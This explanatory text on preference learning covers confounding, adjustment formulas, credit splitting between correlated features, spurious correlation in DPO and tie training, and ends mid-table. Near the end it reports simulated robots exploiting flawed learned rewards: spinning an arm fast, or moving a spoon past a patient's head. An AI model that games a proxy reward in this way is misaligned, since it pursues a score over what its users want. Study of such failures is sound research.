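Tomlinson and colleagues also tried to manage without facts about customers, using sales records from an online shop. They grouped customers by the products each customer had looked at and fitted a separate model to each group. This described the purchases better than a model that inferred the groups from the purchases. The approach assumes that people look at the kinds of products they like, and it makes predictions only for customers already on record.

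### When nobody recorded the options

All these corrections require a list of the options each person could choose from. In *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, Guevara (2026) proposes using the options the same person has chosen before when that list is missing. In the paper's simulation, 1,000 people each considered ten options out of 100. Assuming that they had considered all 100 produced a 32 per cent error in the estimated relative importance of two features. Using only the options from each person's latest choice and five earlier ones reduced the error to 4.6 per cent, which could be due to chance.

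Guevara proves that the estimates approach the truth as the numbers of people and past choices grow, provided that the options, their features and people's tastes stay the same. When the features varied between occasions, using five past choices gave an error of 13 per cent in the other direction. The error fell to 1 per cent with 40 past choices, but by then three quarters of the people had chosen all ten options at least once. The substitute would not help Ana's assistant if trade fairs had filled the central hotel. She stayed there twice, so a list of options drawn from her history would include it for every trip, even the 16 when it had no rooms.

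Other economists assume less. Guevara explains that some assume only that each person considered at least a certain number of options, which usually yields a range of possible preferences instead of a single estimate. Assuming that the options people consider are unrelated to their preferences would narrow the range, but *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* (2024) warns that this rules out important cases, including people who search through options one at a time.

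### Back-door adjustment

Stratification gives one rate per circumstance. To predict what would happen if someone changed a feature across the board, an analyst has to combine those rates, and *back-door adjustment* is the standard way to do so:

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_c P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)$$

Here $y$ is the choice, $x$ the feature and $c$ the confounder, and $do(x)$ means that someone sets the feature to $x$ rather than observing it there. The formula takes the rate of choice at each value of the confounder and averages these rates, weighting each by how common that value is overall. The name comes from causal graphs, where a confounder creates a path that enters the supposed cause from behind, through an arrow pointing into it.

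*Addressing Confounding Feature Issue for Causal Recommendation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies the formula to video recommendation. People finish short videos more often than long ones whether or not they like them, and a video's length correlates with its content because its creator chooses both. Suppose a user finishes 80 per cent of short comedies and 90 per cent of short documentaries, but 40 per cent of long comedies and 50 per cent of long documentaries. This user finishes documentaries more often at either length. But if nine comedies in ten are short and nine documentaries in ten are long, the overall rates are 76 per cent for comedies and 54 per cent for documentaries, so a naive learner recommends comedies. If half of all videos are short, the formula weights the two lengths equally and gives 60 per cent for comedies and 70 per cent for documentaries.

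He and colleagues trained recommenders on which videos people finished and tested them on which videos people "liked", a signal that correlates much less with video length. On data from the Chinese app Kuaishou, their method placed 10.9 per cent of the liked videos in its top ten. An ordinary model placed 7.8 per cent there when it had length as an input and 7.6 per cent when it did not. Removing length from the inputs therefore did not help, probably because other properties of a video reveal how long it is. The adjustment assumes that the analyst knows the confounder and has a record of it, and He and colleagues handle only one confounder at a time. The data must also include videos of different lengths within each genre, such as some long comedies and some short documentaries.

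Ordinary engineering can keep recommendation companies from meeting these conditions, even though their own programs decide what people see. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (Merkov, Rohde and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the advertising company Criteo, gives a simulated example. A program first recommends items at random, then on the basis of one feature, and then on the basis of two. The engineers then decide that the second feature is not worth the effort, so they return to the one-feature model and train it on the previous day's records, as before. The second feature influenced the recommendations in those records and also affects clicks, but the simpler model ignores it, so the click rate drops for a day. It recovers once the training records come from the simpler model's own recommendations.

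In a second simulation, the engineers compare the two versions side by side and train both on the combined records. The simpler version performs badly for as long as the comparison lasts. Training each version on its own records solves the problem but leaves each with less data. Ana's assistant could have the same problem if an earlier version had used her calendar to decide which hotels to show her, and its successor learned from the resulting bookings without access to the calendar.

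### Front-door adjustment

Some confounders, such as a passing mood, never enter the records. *Front-door adjustment* can cope with them if the supposed cause works entirely through an intermediate variable that the confounder does not affect directly. The analyst estimates how the cause changes the intermediate variable, then how the intermediate variable changes the outcome, and chains the two together:

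$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_m P(m \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(y \mid x', m)\,P(x')$$

Here $m$ is the intermediate variable. The inner sum is a back-door adjustment that holds the original cause constant while $m$ varies.

*Deconfounded Causal Collaborative Filtering* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2021) uses a product's fixed properties, such as colour and brand, as the intermediate variable. A shopper's mood may affect which laptop they look at and whether they like it, but it can't affect the laptop's colour. The method assumes that the product influences the shopper only through the listed properties. Xu and colleagues accept that this assumption will fail, but expect little harm if the properties carry most of the influence.

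A more basic problem is that the inner sum requires combining every product with every set of properties, and a silver laptop never appears in the records with the properties of a red one. Xu and colleagues concede that this makes the quantity they want unidentifiable, and they estimate it from similar products. They report better recommendations than earlier methods on shopping and review data from Amazon and Yelp. That is a good reason to use the method for recommendations, but accurate predictions don't make the causal quantity identifiable. The method also treats a product's properties as one bundle, so it wouldn't divide the credit between Ana's gym and her hotel's location.

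### Relationships that stay stable

Another approach, which needs no list of confounders, compares records from several *environments*, such as different cities or years, and relies only on relationships that hold in all of them. Suppose Ana also makes work trips to a second city, where the central hotel has the gym and the airport hotel has none, and she again stays at the airport hotel on 90 per cent of trips. She now chooses the hotel with the gym on 90 per cent of trips to the first city but only 10 per cent of trips to the second, so a learner using this approach stops treating the gym as a reason for her choices.

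The second city does not separate A from E, because Ana has an early flight in both places. Adding holidays as a third environment would separate them. But if E is true, the attraction of the airport disappears on holiday, and a learner that discards every unstable relationship will discard a real preference unless it can represent the early flight in its formula.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Feder, Horowitz and colleagues, 2022) identifies a source of instability in how users themselves reason. In one example, a shopper looks at a vintage-style coat online. She can't see when it was made, so she guesses whether it is genuine based partly on how far she trusts the seller. Suppose a genuine coat is worth 100 to her and a copy would lose her 50. If she thinks the coat has an 80 per cent chance of being genuine, its expected value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 70, and she buys it. If a seller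 she trusts less offers the same coat with the same photograph, and she puts the chance at only 20 per cent, the expected value is −20 and she doesn't buy it. Her reasoning therefore creates a correlation between the seller and her choice.

A learner that uses only what the shopper saw builds the average suspicion of past sellers into its estimate of the coats, so it fails with a new seller. A learner that also uses the date of manufacture from the seller's database may attribute her choices to a fact she never knew. Feder and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training that grows when the items' environment can be identified from the model's internal representation of them.

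The right penalty depends on what users believe about cause and effect. If they think an item's description and rating make it worth having, the model's predictions should have the same distribution in every environment. If they think the item's worth produces its description and rating, the distribution should be the same across environments only among items that received the same response, so the penalty compares chosen items with chosen items and rejected items with rejected items.

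Users' beliefs can matter even when the training data don't reveal them. Feder and colleagues distinguish *believers*, who think a site's recommendation follows from an item's qualities, from *sceptics*, who think the site shows whichever qualities suit a recommendation it has already chosen. They prove that the same model can best fit each group's past choices even though the two groups need different models in new environments. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in a simulation of this case.

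| Training | Sceptics, familiar environments | Sceptics, new environment | Believers, familiar environments | Believers, new environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 78.0 | 50.0 | 89.8 | 75.1 |
| Penalty, one model for everyone | 70.0 | 64.6 | 78.9 | 78.1 |
| Penalty, a model for each group | 71.1 | 75.6 | 88.5 | 85.2 |

Without the penalty, the model's predictions for sceptics in a new environment were no better than guessing. Separate models with the penalty lost some accuracy in familiar environments but did best in the new one.

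Two further experiments used beer reviews, where tastes changed from year to year, and pictures of clothes, where the link between an item's colour and people's choices weakened and then reversed. The penalty that matched the users' beliefs kept predictions fairly steady, while the alternatives failed when the change was large. In years when beer tastes resembled those in the training data, the matching penalty did not perform best. Feder and colleagues had added the spurious correlations to the data and constructed the choices to fit a known belief, so these experiments test the remedy but provide no evidence of how real shoppers think.

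A working system would have to find out each user's beliefs by experiment or make an informed guess. The guess can be rough. In the simulation with believers and sceptics, separate models still beat an ordinary model trained on everyone, even after a quarter of each group had been moved into the other. Less is known about whether the approach carries over to reward models for text. In 2025, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar left a full treatment of that question to future work.

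## How learning algorithms divide credit among correlated features

Any weights for the gym and for nearness to the airport that add up to 2.2 fit Ana's work trips equally well, and more trips of the same kind would not narrow the choice. A learning algorithm still outputs one pair of weights, and which pair depends on details unrelated to Ana, such as the units of each feature, the order of the records and the length of training.

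### Penalties and units

Most learners penalize large weights because they otherwise tend to fit chance patterns in small samples. An *L2 penalty* is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This sum is 2.2² = 4.84 if either the gym or nearness gets all the credit, but only 2.42 if each gets a weight of 1.1, so the learner splits the credit equally. An *L1 penalty* is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. This sum is 2.2 for weights of 2.2 and 0, 1.1 and 1.1, or 0.3 and 1.9, so the penalty is the same for every split without a negative weight. The split then depends on the program's starting point or the order in which it updates the weights.

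An equal split matches none of the three explanations. If the gym moves to the central hotel, the two weights of 1.1 cancel out and the program predicts a probability of 0.5 for the airport hotel. The right figure is 0.1 if Ana likes gyms and 0.9 if she likes airports. The split also depends on how many columns the database has. If someone adds a column for a free airport shuttle, and the airport hotel has one, the L2 penalty gives each of the three features a weight of 0.73. Location then gets two thirds of the credit because it has two columns, even though Ana's trips are the same.

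Units matter too. Suppose the database scores the gym as 0 or 1 but nearness as 0 or 2, and the learner has to explain a score difference of 1. It needs weights with

$$w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$$

The minimum-norm solution, the pair of weights with the smallest sum of squares, is 1/5 for the gym and 2/5 for nearness. Nearness contributes 2 × 2/5 to the score, so it gets 4/5 of the credit. An L1 penalty would give nearness all the credit, because a weight of 1/2 on nearness produces the same score as a weight of 1 on the gym.

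L2 regularization splits Ana's score difference of 2.2 into 1.76 for nearness and 0.44 for the gym. If only the central hotel has a gym, the program predicts a probability of 0.79 that she will choose the airport hotel. If the database had used the larger scale for the gym instead, that probability would have been 0.21. The choice of units can therefore change which hotel the assistant books.

Engineers usually rescale features so that they all vary by the same amount. This removes the effect of units, but it builds in the assumption that a typical difference in one feature matters about as much as a typical difference in another. In Bayesian terms, the L2 penalty is a prior centred on zero with the same variance for every weight. In a neural network that processes text, the scales depend on how strongly the network already represents each property, rather than being set by hand.

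The same effect occurs without the penalty. Most reward models learn by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that improves the fit. Each step is proportional to the value of the feature. If both weights start at zero, the weight on a feature with twice the scale grows twice as fast, and that feature's contribution to the score grows four times as fast. The weights again end at 1/5 and 2/5.

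### What the learner meets first

The order of the records matters when a program updates its weights after each one. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule of this kind to explain how animals learn that one event predicts another. In the notation used here, the change in the weight on feature $i$ is

$$\Delta w_i = \eta\, f_i \Big(r - \sum_j w_j f_j\Big)$$

Here $r$ is the outcome, the sum is the prediction, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. All the features present on an occasion share one error, the gap between outcome and prediction. Once that error reaches zero, no weight changes.

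The rule accounts for *blocking*, which Leon Kamin had found in experiments with rats. If a rat has learned to expect a shock after a noise, and a light is then presented with the noise before the shock, the rat shows little fear of the light. The noise already predicts the shock, so there is no prediction error from which to learn about the light.

Suppose Ana books the airport hotel on every trip, each booking counts as an outcome of 1, and the learning rate is 0.2. The assistant's database has listed gyms from the start but lists distances only from the eleventh trip. The gym has a weight of 0.2 after one trip, 0.36 after two, and 0.89 after ten. From then on, the algorithm divides the remaining error of 0.11 equally between the two features, so their weights end up at about 0.95 for the gym and 0.05 for nearness. If the database had listed both from the start, each would have ended up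 with a weight of 0.5.

Kamin's rats had some reason to ignore the light, because in the early trials shocks followed the noise without the light. Ana's first ten trips provide no such evidence about the gym, because the airport was just as near on those trips but the database did not record this.

### Features that are easy to learn

Something similar happens within a single training run, even when every feature is recorded from the start. Under the logistic rule, each preference pair moves the weights in proportion to $1 - P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gives to the recorded choice. A pair with a predicted probability of 0.99 therefore has one fiftieth of the effect of a pair at 0.5. If one feature quickly makes most predictions confident, the pairs then do little to change the weights of features that take longer to learn. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious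 Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, trace this idea through earlier research on classifiers, where it is called *gradient starvation*. They consider a 2025 analysis by Simone Bombari and Marco Mondelli the closest to their own. Bombari and Mondelli derived exact solutions for linear models with many features and showed how correlations in the data lead to reliance on spurious features.

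An experiment by Moya and colleagues shows how strongly a network can rely on an easy feature. They simulated options with a hidden quality that determined which option won. Ten causal features reflected this quality with a noise level of 1, while one shortcut feature reflected it with a noise level of 0.15, making the shortcut a more precise measure of quality than the ten causal features combined. A fixed random network scrambled all the features together, and a second network learned to score the options from the scrambled version. When the researchers reversed the spurious correlations in a test, the trained network picked the better option about 25 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

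### Where the weights settle

An early lead for a spurious feature would do little harm if longer training removed it. Moya and colleagues analysed where the weights end up in *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without first fitting a separate reward model. Their main results assume the model scores an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. Moya and colleagues also show that the same mechanisms apply to ordinary reward models.

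For each pair of options, let $\Delta\phi$ be the vector of feature differences, the chosen option minus the rejected one. Let $\mu$ be the average of $\Delta\phi$ over all pairs, and let $\Sigma$ be the matrix whose $(i,j)$ entry is the average product of the differences in features $i$ and $j$. Training changes the model's weights by $\theta$, and a setting $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The model's probability for the recorded choice is then the logistic function of $\beta\theta^\top\Delta\phi$.

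Each pair pushes the weights by $\beta(1-P)\Delta\phi$. While score differences are small, $1-P$ is close to $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{\beta}{4}\theta^\top\Delta\phi$, so the average push over all pairs is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\mu - \frac{\beta^2}{4}\Sigma\theta$$

The first term pulls the weights towards whatever the chosen options have more of. It acts from the first step of training, on causal and spurious features alike. The second term is a resistance that grows with the weights. Training settles where the two cancel:

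$$\Sigma\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\mu$$

The approximation gives probabilities to within 0.02 for score differences up to 1, and to within 0.12 for differences up to 2.

Suppose that Ana compares a wide range of hotels, that nearness is the causal feature and that the gym is spurious. Set $\beta$ to 1, let both differences have an average square of 1, and let their average product be 0.8. The equilibrium condition then becomes two equations:

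$$\theta_{near} + 0.8\,\theta_{gym} = 2\mu_{near}$$
$$0.8\,\theta_{near} + \theta_{gym} = 2\mu_{gym}$$

If the chosen hotels lead by 0.5 on average in both nearness and gyms, then μ = (0.5, 0.5) and each weight is 1/1.8, or about 0.56, so the gym gets half the credit. If they lead by 0.5 in nearness and 0.4 in gyms, then μ = (0.5, 0.4) and the weights are 1 for nearness and 0 for the gym.

Solving the equations for the gym shows why such a small change matters so much:

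$$\theta_{gym} = \frac{2\mu_{gym}}{1 - 0.8^2} - \frac{2 \times 0.8\,\mu_{near}}{1 - 0.8^2}$$

Moya and colleagues call the first term *mean spurious bias*, which arises when the chosen options have more of the spurious feature on average. They call the second *correlation leakage* because it shifts weight between features that vary together. With μ = (0.5, 0.5), the terms are 2.78 and −2.22, which sum to 0.56. With μ = (0.5, 0.4), they are 2.22 and −2.22, which sum to zero.

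When gyms and nearness are positively correlated, the "leakage" term is negative, although its name suggests that the gym receives a share of the credit for nearness. If the nearer hotels on offer were more likely to have gyms, but the hotels Ana chose had gyms no more often than those she rejected, the learner would conclude that she avoids gyms.

### When the real cause keeps its credit

Moya and colleagues prove that if there is either a mean spurious bias or a correlation between causal and spurious features, the spurious weight is "generically" different from zero, meaning that the exceptions make up a vanishingly small share of all possible values. One exception is μ = (0.5, 0.4), where there is both a bias and a correlation, but they cancel exactly. If the average lead in gyms were 0.41 instead of 0.4, the gym would get a weight of about 0.06.

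Real averages are not random draws, however, and an important kind of user produces this exception. Suppose Ana cares only about nearness, with a weight of 1, and follows the logistic rule. In the same approximation, her chosen hotels lead by 0.5 in nearness. Because gyms go along with nearness at a rate of 0.8, her chosen hotels also lead by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 in gyms. A learner with enough data then gives the gym no credit. More generally, maximum likelihood recovers the true weights from unlimited data if choices follow the logistic rule, the records include every feature the user weighs, and no feature is an exact combination of the others.

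The cause loses credit when the database measures it poorly. Suppose Ana cares only about the travel time to her gate, but the database has only the straight-line distance to the airport. The gym correlates at 0.8 with travel time, and the errors in the distance are unrelated to gyms. If her weight on travel time is 1 and every feature has the same scale, the equilibrium equations give these weights.

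| Correlation between recorded distance and travel time | Weight on distance | Weight on gym |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Distance not in the database | none | 0.80 |

The gym gets more credit than distance as soon as it predicts travel time better. Equal averages, as in μ = (0.5, 0.5), can arise when both features are equally imperfect measures of something missing from the database. Similarly, the network in Moya and colleagues' shortcut experiment received only noisy reports of quality.

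Even when a cause is recorded perfectly, the learning algorithm can shift some of its credit to a correlated feature. If nearness and the gym have a correlation of 0.8, an L2 penalty that adds 0.2 to each diagonal entry of Σ changes their weights from 1 and 0 to 0.7 and 0.2. Stopping training early has a similar effect, because gradient descent learns the sum of the two weights faster than their difference, nine times as fast at this correlation. When the sum reaches 99 per cent of its final value, nearness has a weight of about 0.70 and the gym still has 0.29. The gym's weight falls back to zero only after much longer training.

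A simulation by Moya and colleagues is consistent with this account. The simulated users cared only about the causal features. Over 15,000 training steps, the weights on the spurious features rose above the predicted level, then drifted down but were still above it at the end. The researchers attribute this to score differences too large for the approximation to hold, but slow separation of correlated features would also produce it. Another of their simulations is harder to explain. The causal features alone again determined the choices, yet accuracy under reversed correlations stayed just below chance with up to 50,000 pairs. That simulation capped the overall size of the weights, which spreads credit much as an L2 penalty does, but it is not obvious that a cap alone would push accuracy below chance.

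Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, argue that training a recommendation system with direct preference optimization (DPO) amplifies correlations produced by circumstances. During the Covid-19 lockdowns, for example, demand for medical, fitness and entertainment products rose together, so a model might learn to link a taste for fitness equipment with medical supplies. They observed that DPO made a language model recommend popular items more often and unpopular ones less often.

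Their proof assumes that a circumstance is more common with chosen items than with rejected ones, which amounts to a mean spurious bias. The case of μ = (0.5, 0.4) shows that such an imbalance makes the weight on the circumstance grow at first, but that the weight need not last. The argument is stronger for real shopping records, because they omit many of the reasons people buy things. Zhao and colleagues sort the training examples into inferred environments, apply a back-door adjustment across them, and penalise the model when its outputs differ between environments. They report an average improvement of 17.17 per cent in tests with four kinds of distribution shift. The method depends on the inferred environments matching the circumstances that matter.

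### The error that more data cannot remove

When the equilibrium gives weight to a spurious feature, more records of the same kind do not help. Moya and colleagues divide a model's loss in new situations into two parts. *Estimation error* comes from the limited sample and shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of training pairs. *Shift error* comes from the difference between the best weights for the training situations and the best weights for the new ones, and it stays the same however many training pairs there are.

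With weights of 0.56 on both nearness and the gym, Ana's preferred hotel has an average score lead of 0.56 in the training data. If gyms become equally common among the hotels she prefers and those she rejects, the lead falls to 0.28. If the gym's average lead changes from 0.5 to −0.5, the preferred hotel's average score lead falls to zero. With a weight of 1 on nearness and 0 on the gym, the score lead would be 0.5 in all three situations.

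Unlike Ana's 20 work trips, these data determine a single pair of weights. More data bring the learner closer to those weights, but they are wrong for other situations. In the experiment with the shortcut, accuracy under reversed correlations stayed at about 25 per cent as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose *tie training* as a remedy. A tie is a pair of options that are equally good but differ in spurious features. The developer randomly labels one option the winner and adds the pair to the ordinary training data, without changing the training method.

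When a user has no preference between two options, the label is random, and training on it penalises confident predictions. Suppose a model scores the hotel with the gym 2 points higher than the other hotel in such a pair. The logistic loss is 0.13 if the label agrees with the model and 2.13 if it disagrees, which averages 1.13. With no lead, the loss is 0.69 either way. Training therefore reduces the lead, and it can do so only through the features that differ between the two options.

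In the equilibrium equation, the random labels make the average difference zero, so the ties add nothing to the pull of μ. They add only to the resistance on the spurious features. Take the case of equal weights of 0.56, and add one tie for every ordinary pair, with an average squared difference of 1 in the gym feature. After division by the share of ordinary pairs, the equations become

$$\theta_{near} + 0.8\,\theta_{gym} = 1$$
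$$0.8\,\theta_{near} + 2\,\theta_{gym} = 1$$

The solution has a weight of 0.88 on nearness and 0.15 on the gym. If the gym feature differs twice as much between the options in a tie, that tie has four times the effect, so one such tie for every four ordinary pairs would give the same result. The weight on nearness rises because the model no longer attributes the effect of nearness to the gym. Ordinary pairs are still needed because the model cannot learn from ties that being near the airport is good.

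The general proof needs an extra condition to exclude unusual sets of ties that would increase reliance on spurious features. In simulations, approximate ties also worked, meaning pairs with small causal differences and large spurious ones. In the shortcut experiment, accuracy under reversed correlations rose from about 25 to about 70 per cent when ties made up a quarter of the training pairs.

To test a language model, Moya and colleagues generated hotel descriptions and trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to recommend one of two hotels. A hotel's value to the user depended on its price, distance, star rating and amenities. Seven other attributes, including the street number, the age of the building and the size of the lobby, had no effect on value. In the training data, however, the researchers set these attributes according to the hotel's value, so better hotels had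 newer buildings and larger lobbies. To create the ties, they paired hotels of nearly equal value, gave one the best irrelevant attributes and the other the worst, and chose the winner at random.

They then tested the model on hotels where the correlations were the same, removed or reversed. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations.

| Training | Same correlations | Suppressed | Reversed |
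|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.25 | 74.00 | 64.20 |
| With ties | 92.40 | 82.85 | 86.70 |

Training with ties recovered most of the accuracy lost under reversal, without lowering accuracy on familiar data. The model trained with ties did better when correlations were reversed than when they were suppressed, possibly because it kept a small positive weight on the irrelevant attributes. Under reversal, those attributes fall reliably as a hotel's value rises, so the weight only narrows the better hotel's lead. Under suppression, they vary independently of value, and this noise can put the worse hotel ahead. The exact mix of ties and ordinary pairs is unclear, because the paper gives the share of ordinary pairs as 30 per cent, but its authors have elsewhere given that figure as the share of ties.

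The model with ties had more training data in total, but its advantage also depended on the contrast within the ties. When the researchers used the same number of ties but let the irrelevant attributes rise with the hotel's value, accuracy under reversal was only 77 per cent.

### Who decides that two options are equal

Someone has to supply the ties, and for a single user this can require answering the original question. Consider two hotels at the same distance from the airport, one with a gym and one without. They are a tie if Ana doesn't care about gyms. If she does, training on them as a tie would erase a real preference. The assistant can't create this tie from its 20 bookings because they don't show whether she cares about gyms.

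A preference can also depend on circumstances. If Ana wants to be near the airport only before an early flight, she likes the two usual hotels equally on holiday but not on a work trip. Adding the holiday tie to the records helps if the assistant's formula includes the early flight, because the tie then reduces the general weight on nearness without changing the weight before early flights. If the formula omits the early flight, the tie also weakens the preference the assistant infers for work trips.

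Critics have objected that tie training only changes the dataset to weaken the spurious correlation. Its defenders agree, but argue that it is an unusually easy way to do so. The alternative is to collect pairs in which the better option scores lower on a spurious feature. Such a pair reduces the spurious weight more than a tie does, but developers can build one only for features they can name and measure, and too many would teach the model to avoid the feature. Ties act on any feature that differs between the two options, including those no one has thought of, and their effect stops when the weight reaches zero.

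Developers could also ask judges to look harder at two nearly equal options and decide which is slightly better. This takes more work, and judges are most likely to be swayed by an irrelevant feature when the decision is close. The options they choose would then tend to have more of that feature, and training on those choices could increase its weight.

A more serious objection is that the judges may be wrong. Suppose people rate chatbot answers after a quick glance, and an answer's appeal at a glance has a correlation of 0.8 with its real quality, while a rating from careful review might have a correlation of 0.95. Training on answers that tie on careful review can reduce the weight a model gives to superficial appeal, but it can't correct errors that the careful reviewers also make, as supporters of the method concede. Tie training addresses the problem of a model learning the wrong lesson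 from good labels, and it still depends on somebody's judgement of which answers are equally good.

Such judgements may be available at little extra cost, because some companies already let the people who compare chatbot answers mark two of them as equally good, and then leave those pairs out of training. It is not yet known whether these natural ties would work as well as constructed ones. Moya and colleagues used synthetic data and small models, and they describe the automatic construction of ties as unsolved.

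### Choosing which ties to use

Ties also use training resources, and many have little effect. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) examines how to choose the most useful ties from an existing pool. If a model already gives the two options in a tie equal scores, training on the pair changes nothing. Otherwise, the tie's usefulness depends on the size of the score difference and on whether training on it reduces the model's overall reliance on spurious features once the other weights have readjusted. Some ties increase that reliance.

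Calculating the full effect of each tie requires an estimate of how every weight would respond. A cheaper method ranks ties by the score difference $m$ alone, ignoring its sign. If the spurious differences in the pool follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of correlations as the training data, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to

$$m \tanh\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)$$

A tie with a score difference of 2 then has about 76 times the expected benefit of one with a difference of 0.2.

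The experiments tested the method on hotels and on pairs of safe and unsafe chatbot answers. In the hotel task, each hotel's value included a random term that none of the listed attributes revealed. In the chatbot task, the safe answer was always preferred, and it usually contained more emojis than the unsafe one in training and fewer in the test. With 500 ties chosen by score difference, accuracy under reversed correlations was 92.1 per cent on hotels and 68.4 per cent on chatbot answers, compared with 74.6 and 59.3 per cent when 500 ties were chosen at random. The advantage of choosing by score difference narrowed as the selection approached the whole pool.

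The researchers made these ties by altering attributes they knew to be irrelevant, for example by removing every emoji from an answer. With ties from real users, ranking by score difference is risky because a large difference can mean either that the model relies on a spurious feature or that the two options were never equal. If Ana does like gyms, and someone wrongly marks two hotels as a tie because they are equally near the airport, even though only one has a gym, a model that has learned her taste will give them very different scores. The method would then select that pair early and train the model to ignore gyms.

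## Experiments in which the learner followed the wrong feature

Researchers have tested for this failure by training a program on data in which two features occur together, then putting it in situations where they don't. Some added the misleading feature themselves, and others found it already in their data. Influential early experiments used *imitation learning*, in which a program copies an expert's actions without estimating what the expert wants.

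### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduces the problem with the example of a neural network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A driver who is braking at one moment is usually still braking at the next, so a network that brakes only when the light is on fits the recordings well. On the road, this network never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after it brakes. A network trained with the dashboard covered has to rely on other cues, such as a pedestrian ahead, and drives better despite having less information.

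Unlike Ana's gym, the light is an effect of the behaviour it predicts. De Haan and colleagues treat the previous moment as the confounder, because what the driver saw and did then affects both the light and the present action. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) instead treats the hazard on the road as the confounder. Under either account, switching the light on by hand would not make the driver brake.

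De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the expert's previous action to what the program could see in simple control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, for example, a small number in the corner of the screen showed the last move. Programs with this extra information either needed many more demonstrations to match programs without it, or never caught up. In Pong, the extra number improved predictions of the expert's moves in unseen recordings, but the program played worse.

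In a 2019 experiment by Wang and colleagues, the correlation arose without anyone planting it. The experiment compared two networks in a driving simulator based on a video game, only one of which saw the car's recent path. That network predicted the expert's actions better on unseen recordings, but it drove only about half as far as the other (145 against 269) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4 on average, with wide variation). Like the brake light, a car's recent path reveals what the driver has just been doing. Swamy describes imitators that begin a turn and then keep turning in circles, because human drivers mostly repeat their last action from one moment to the next.

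Leaving out the history is a crude remedy because it also removes information that a driver needs. De Haan and colleagues instead search for the variables that influence the expert. Each variable either influences the expert or doesn't, so *n* variables allow 2ⁿ causal graphs. They train one network that receives each observation with a list of the variables it may use, so it contains a separate driving rule for every graph. With only a pedestrian and a brake light, there are four graphs. The rules "brake for pedestrians" and "brake when the light is on" agree in most of the recordings but disagree when a pedestrian steps out and the light is off. The researchers look for such disagreements and ask the expert what to do. If the expert brakes, the graph in which only the light matters becomes less likely.

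Where no expert is available, the program can try the rules and score each run. Both expert queries and trial runs found the correct graph in two control tasks, a car that must climb a hill and a one-legged robot that hops. Trial runs succeeded within tens of attempts, whereas a rival imitation method needed about 1,500 to do as well on the hopping robot. Expert queries didn't work on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to agreement with the expert being an imperfect proxy for playing well. The method also depends on each variable describing one thing. When the researchers mixed the variables of the hill task, the score after expert queries fell from −140 to −165.

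In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) avoid querying the expert by varying the state in which each run begins. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never discards a variable that influences the expert.

### Robots that learn from comparisons

Learning a reward model adds another step that can go wrong, because the program first estimates what people want and then looks for behaviour that scores highly on that estimate. Tien and colleagues examined this in three simulated tasks. In *Reacher*, a two-jointed arm must move its fingertip to a target. In *Feeding*, a robot must bring a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in *Itch Scratching* it must find and scratch an itch on a person's arm.

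The researchers trained an expert program on the true reward, which was a known formula. They then varied the share of its moves that were random, from none to all, to produce runs of very different quality. They compared every pair of runs, using the formula rather than human judges to pick the winner, so 324 runs produced 52,326 preference pairs. They trained a neural network to learn a reward from these pairs, then trained a second program for a million steps to maximise the learned reward. The table gives the results with the largest data set, averaged over three repetitions.

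| Task | New pairs the reward model predicted correctly | Success after practice on the learned reward | Success after practice on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The poor behaviour came from the learned reward, not from a failure to optimise it. In Reacher, the failed behaviour scored 45.0 under the learned reward and the competent behaviour 3.4, while under the true reward they scored −42.7 and −5.6. The program had learned to spin the arm very fast, which the reward model scored highly. In Feeding, the robot moved its arm into, past and behind the patient's head. More data raised success in Feeding from 5.7 per cent with 780 pairs to 60.3 per cent, but in Reacher only from 4 to 10 per cent.

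### Why optimisation enlarges a small error

A learned reward $\hat r$ is the true reward $r$ plus an error $e$:

$$\hat r(x) = r(x) + e(x)$$

A test on new pairs measures how often the error in $\hat r$ puts two options like those in the records in the wrong order. An optimiser searches a much wider range of options for the highest $\hat r$, and a high $\hat r$ can come from a large error as well as from a large true reward.

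In Reacher, the true reward $r$ is minus the distance to the target, minus a penalty for effort. It can never exceed zero, so there is little left to gain from it once the fingertip is near the target. The reward model had also given a slight positive weight to joint speed, which can become very large. The recorded runs contained no spinning that fast, so neither the training pairs nor the test pairs could show that the weight was harmful.

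The same thing could happen to Ana. Suppose she cares only about nearness, with a weight of 1, but her assistant has learned weights of 0.96 for nearness and 0.06 for gym size. Gym sizes in her records range from 0 to 1, so they change a hotel's score by at most 0.06. But if the assistant searches every hotel in the region, it may find a distant sports resort with a nearness of 0 and a gym of size 20.

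| Hotel | Learned score | Ana's true score |
|---|---|---|
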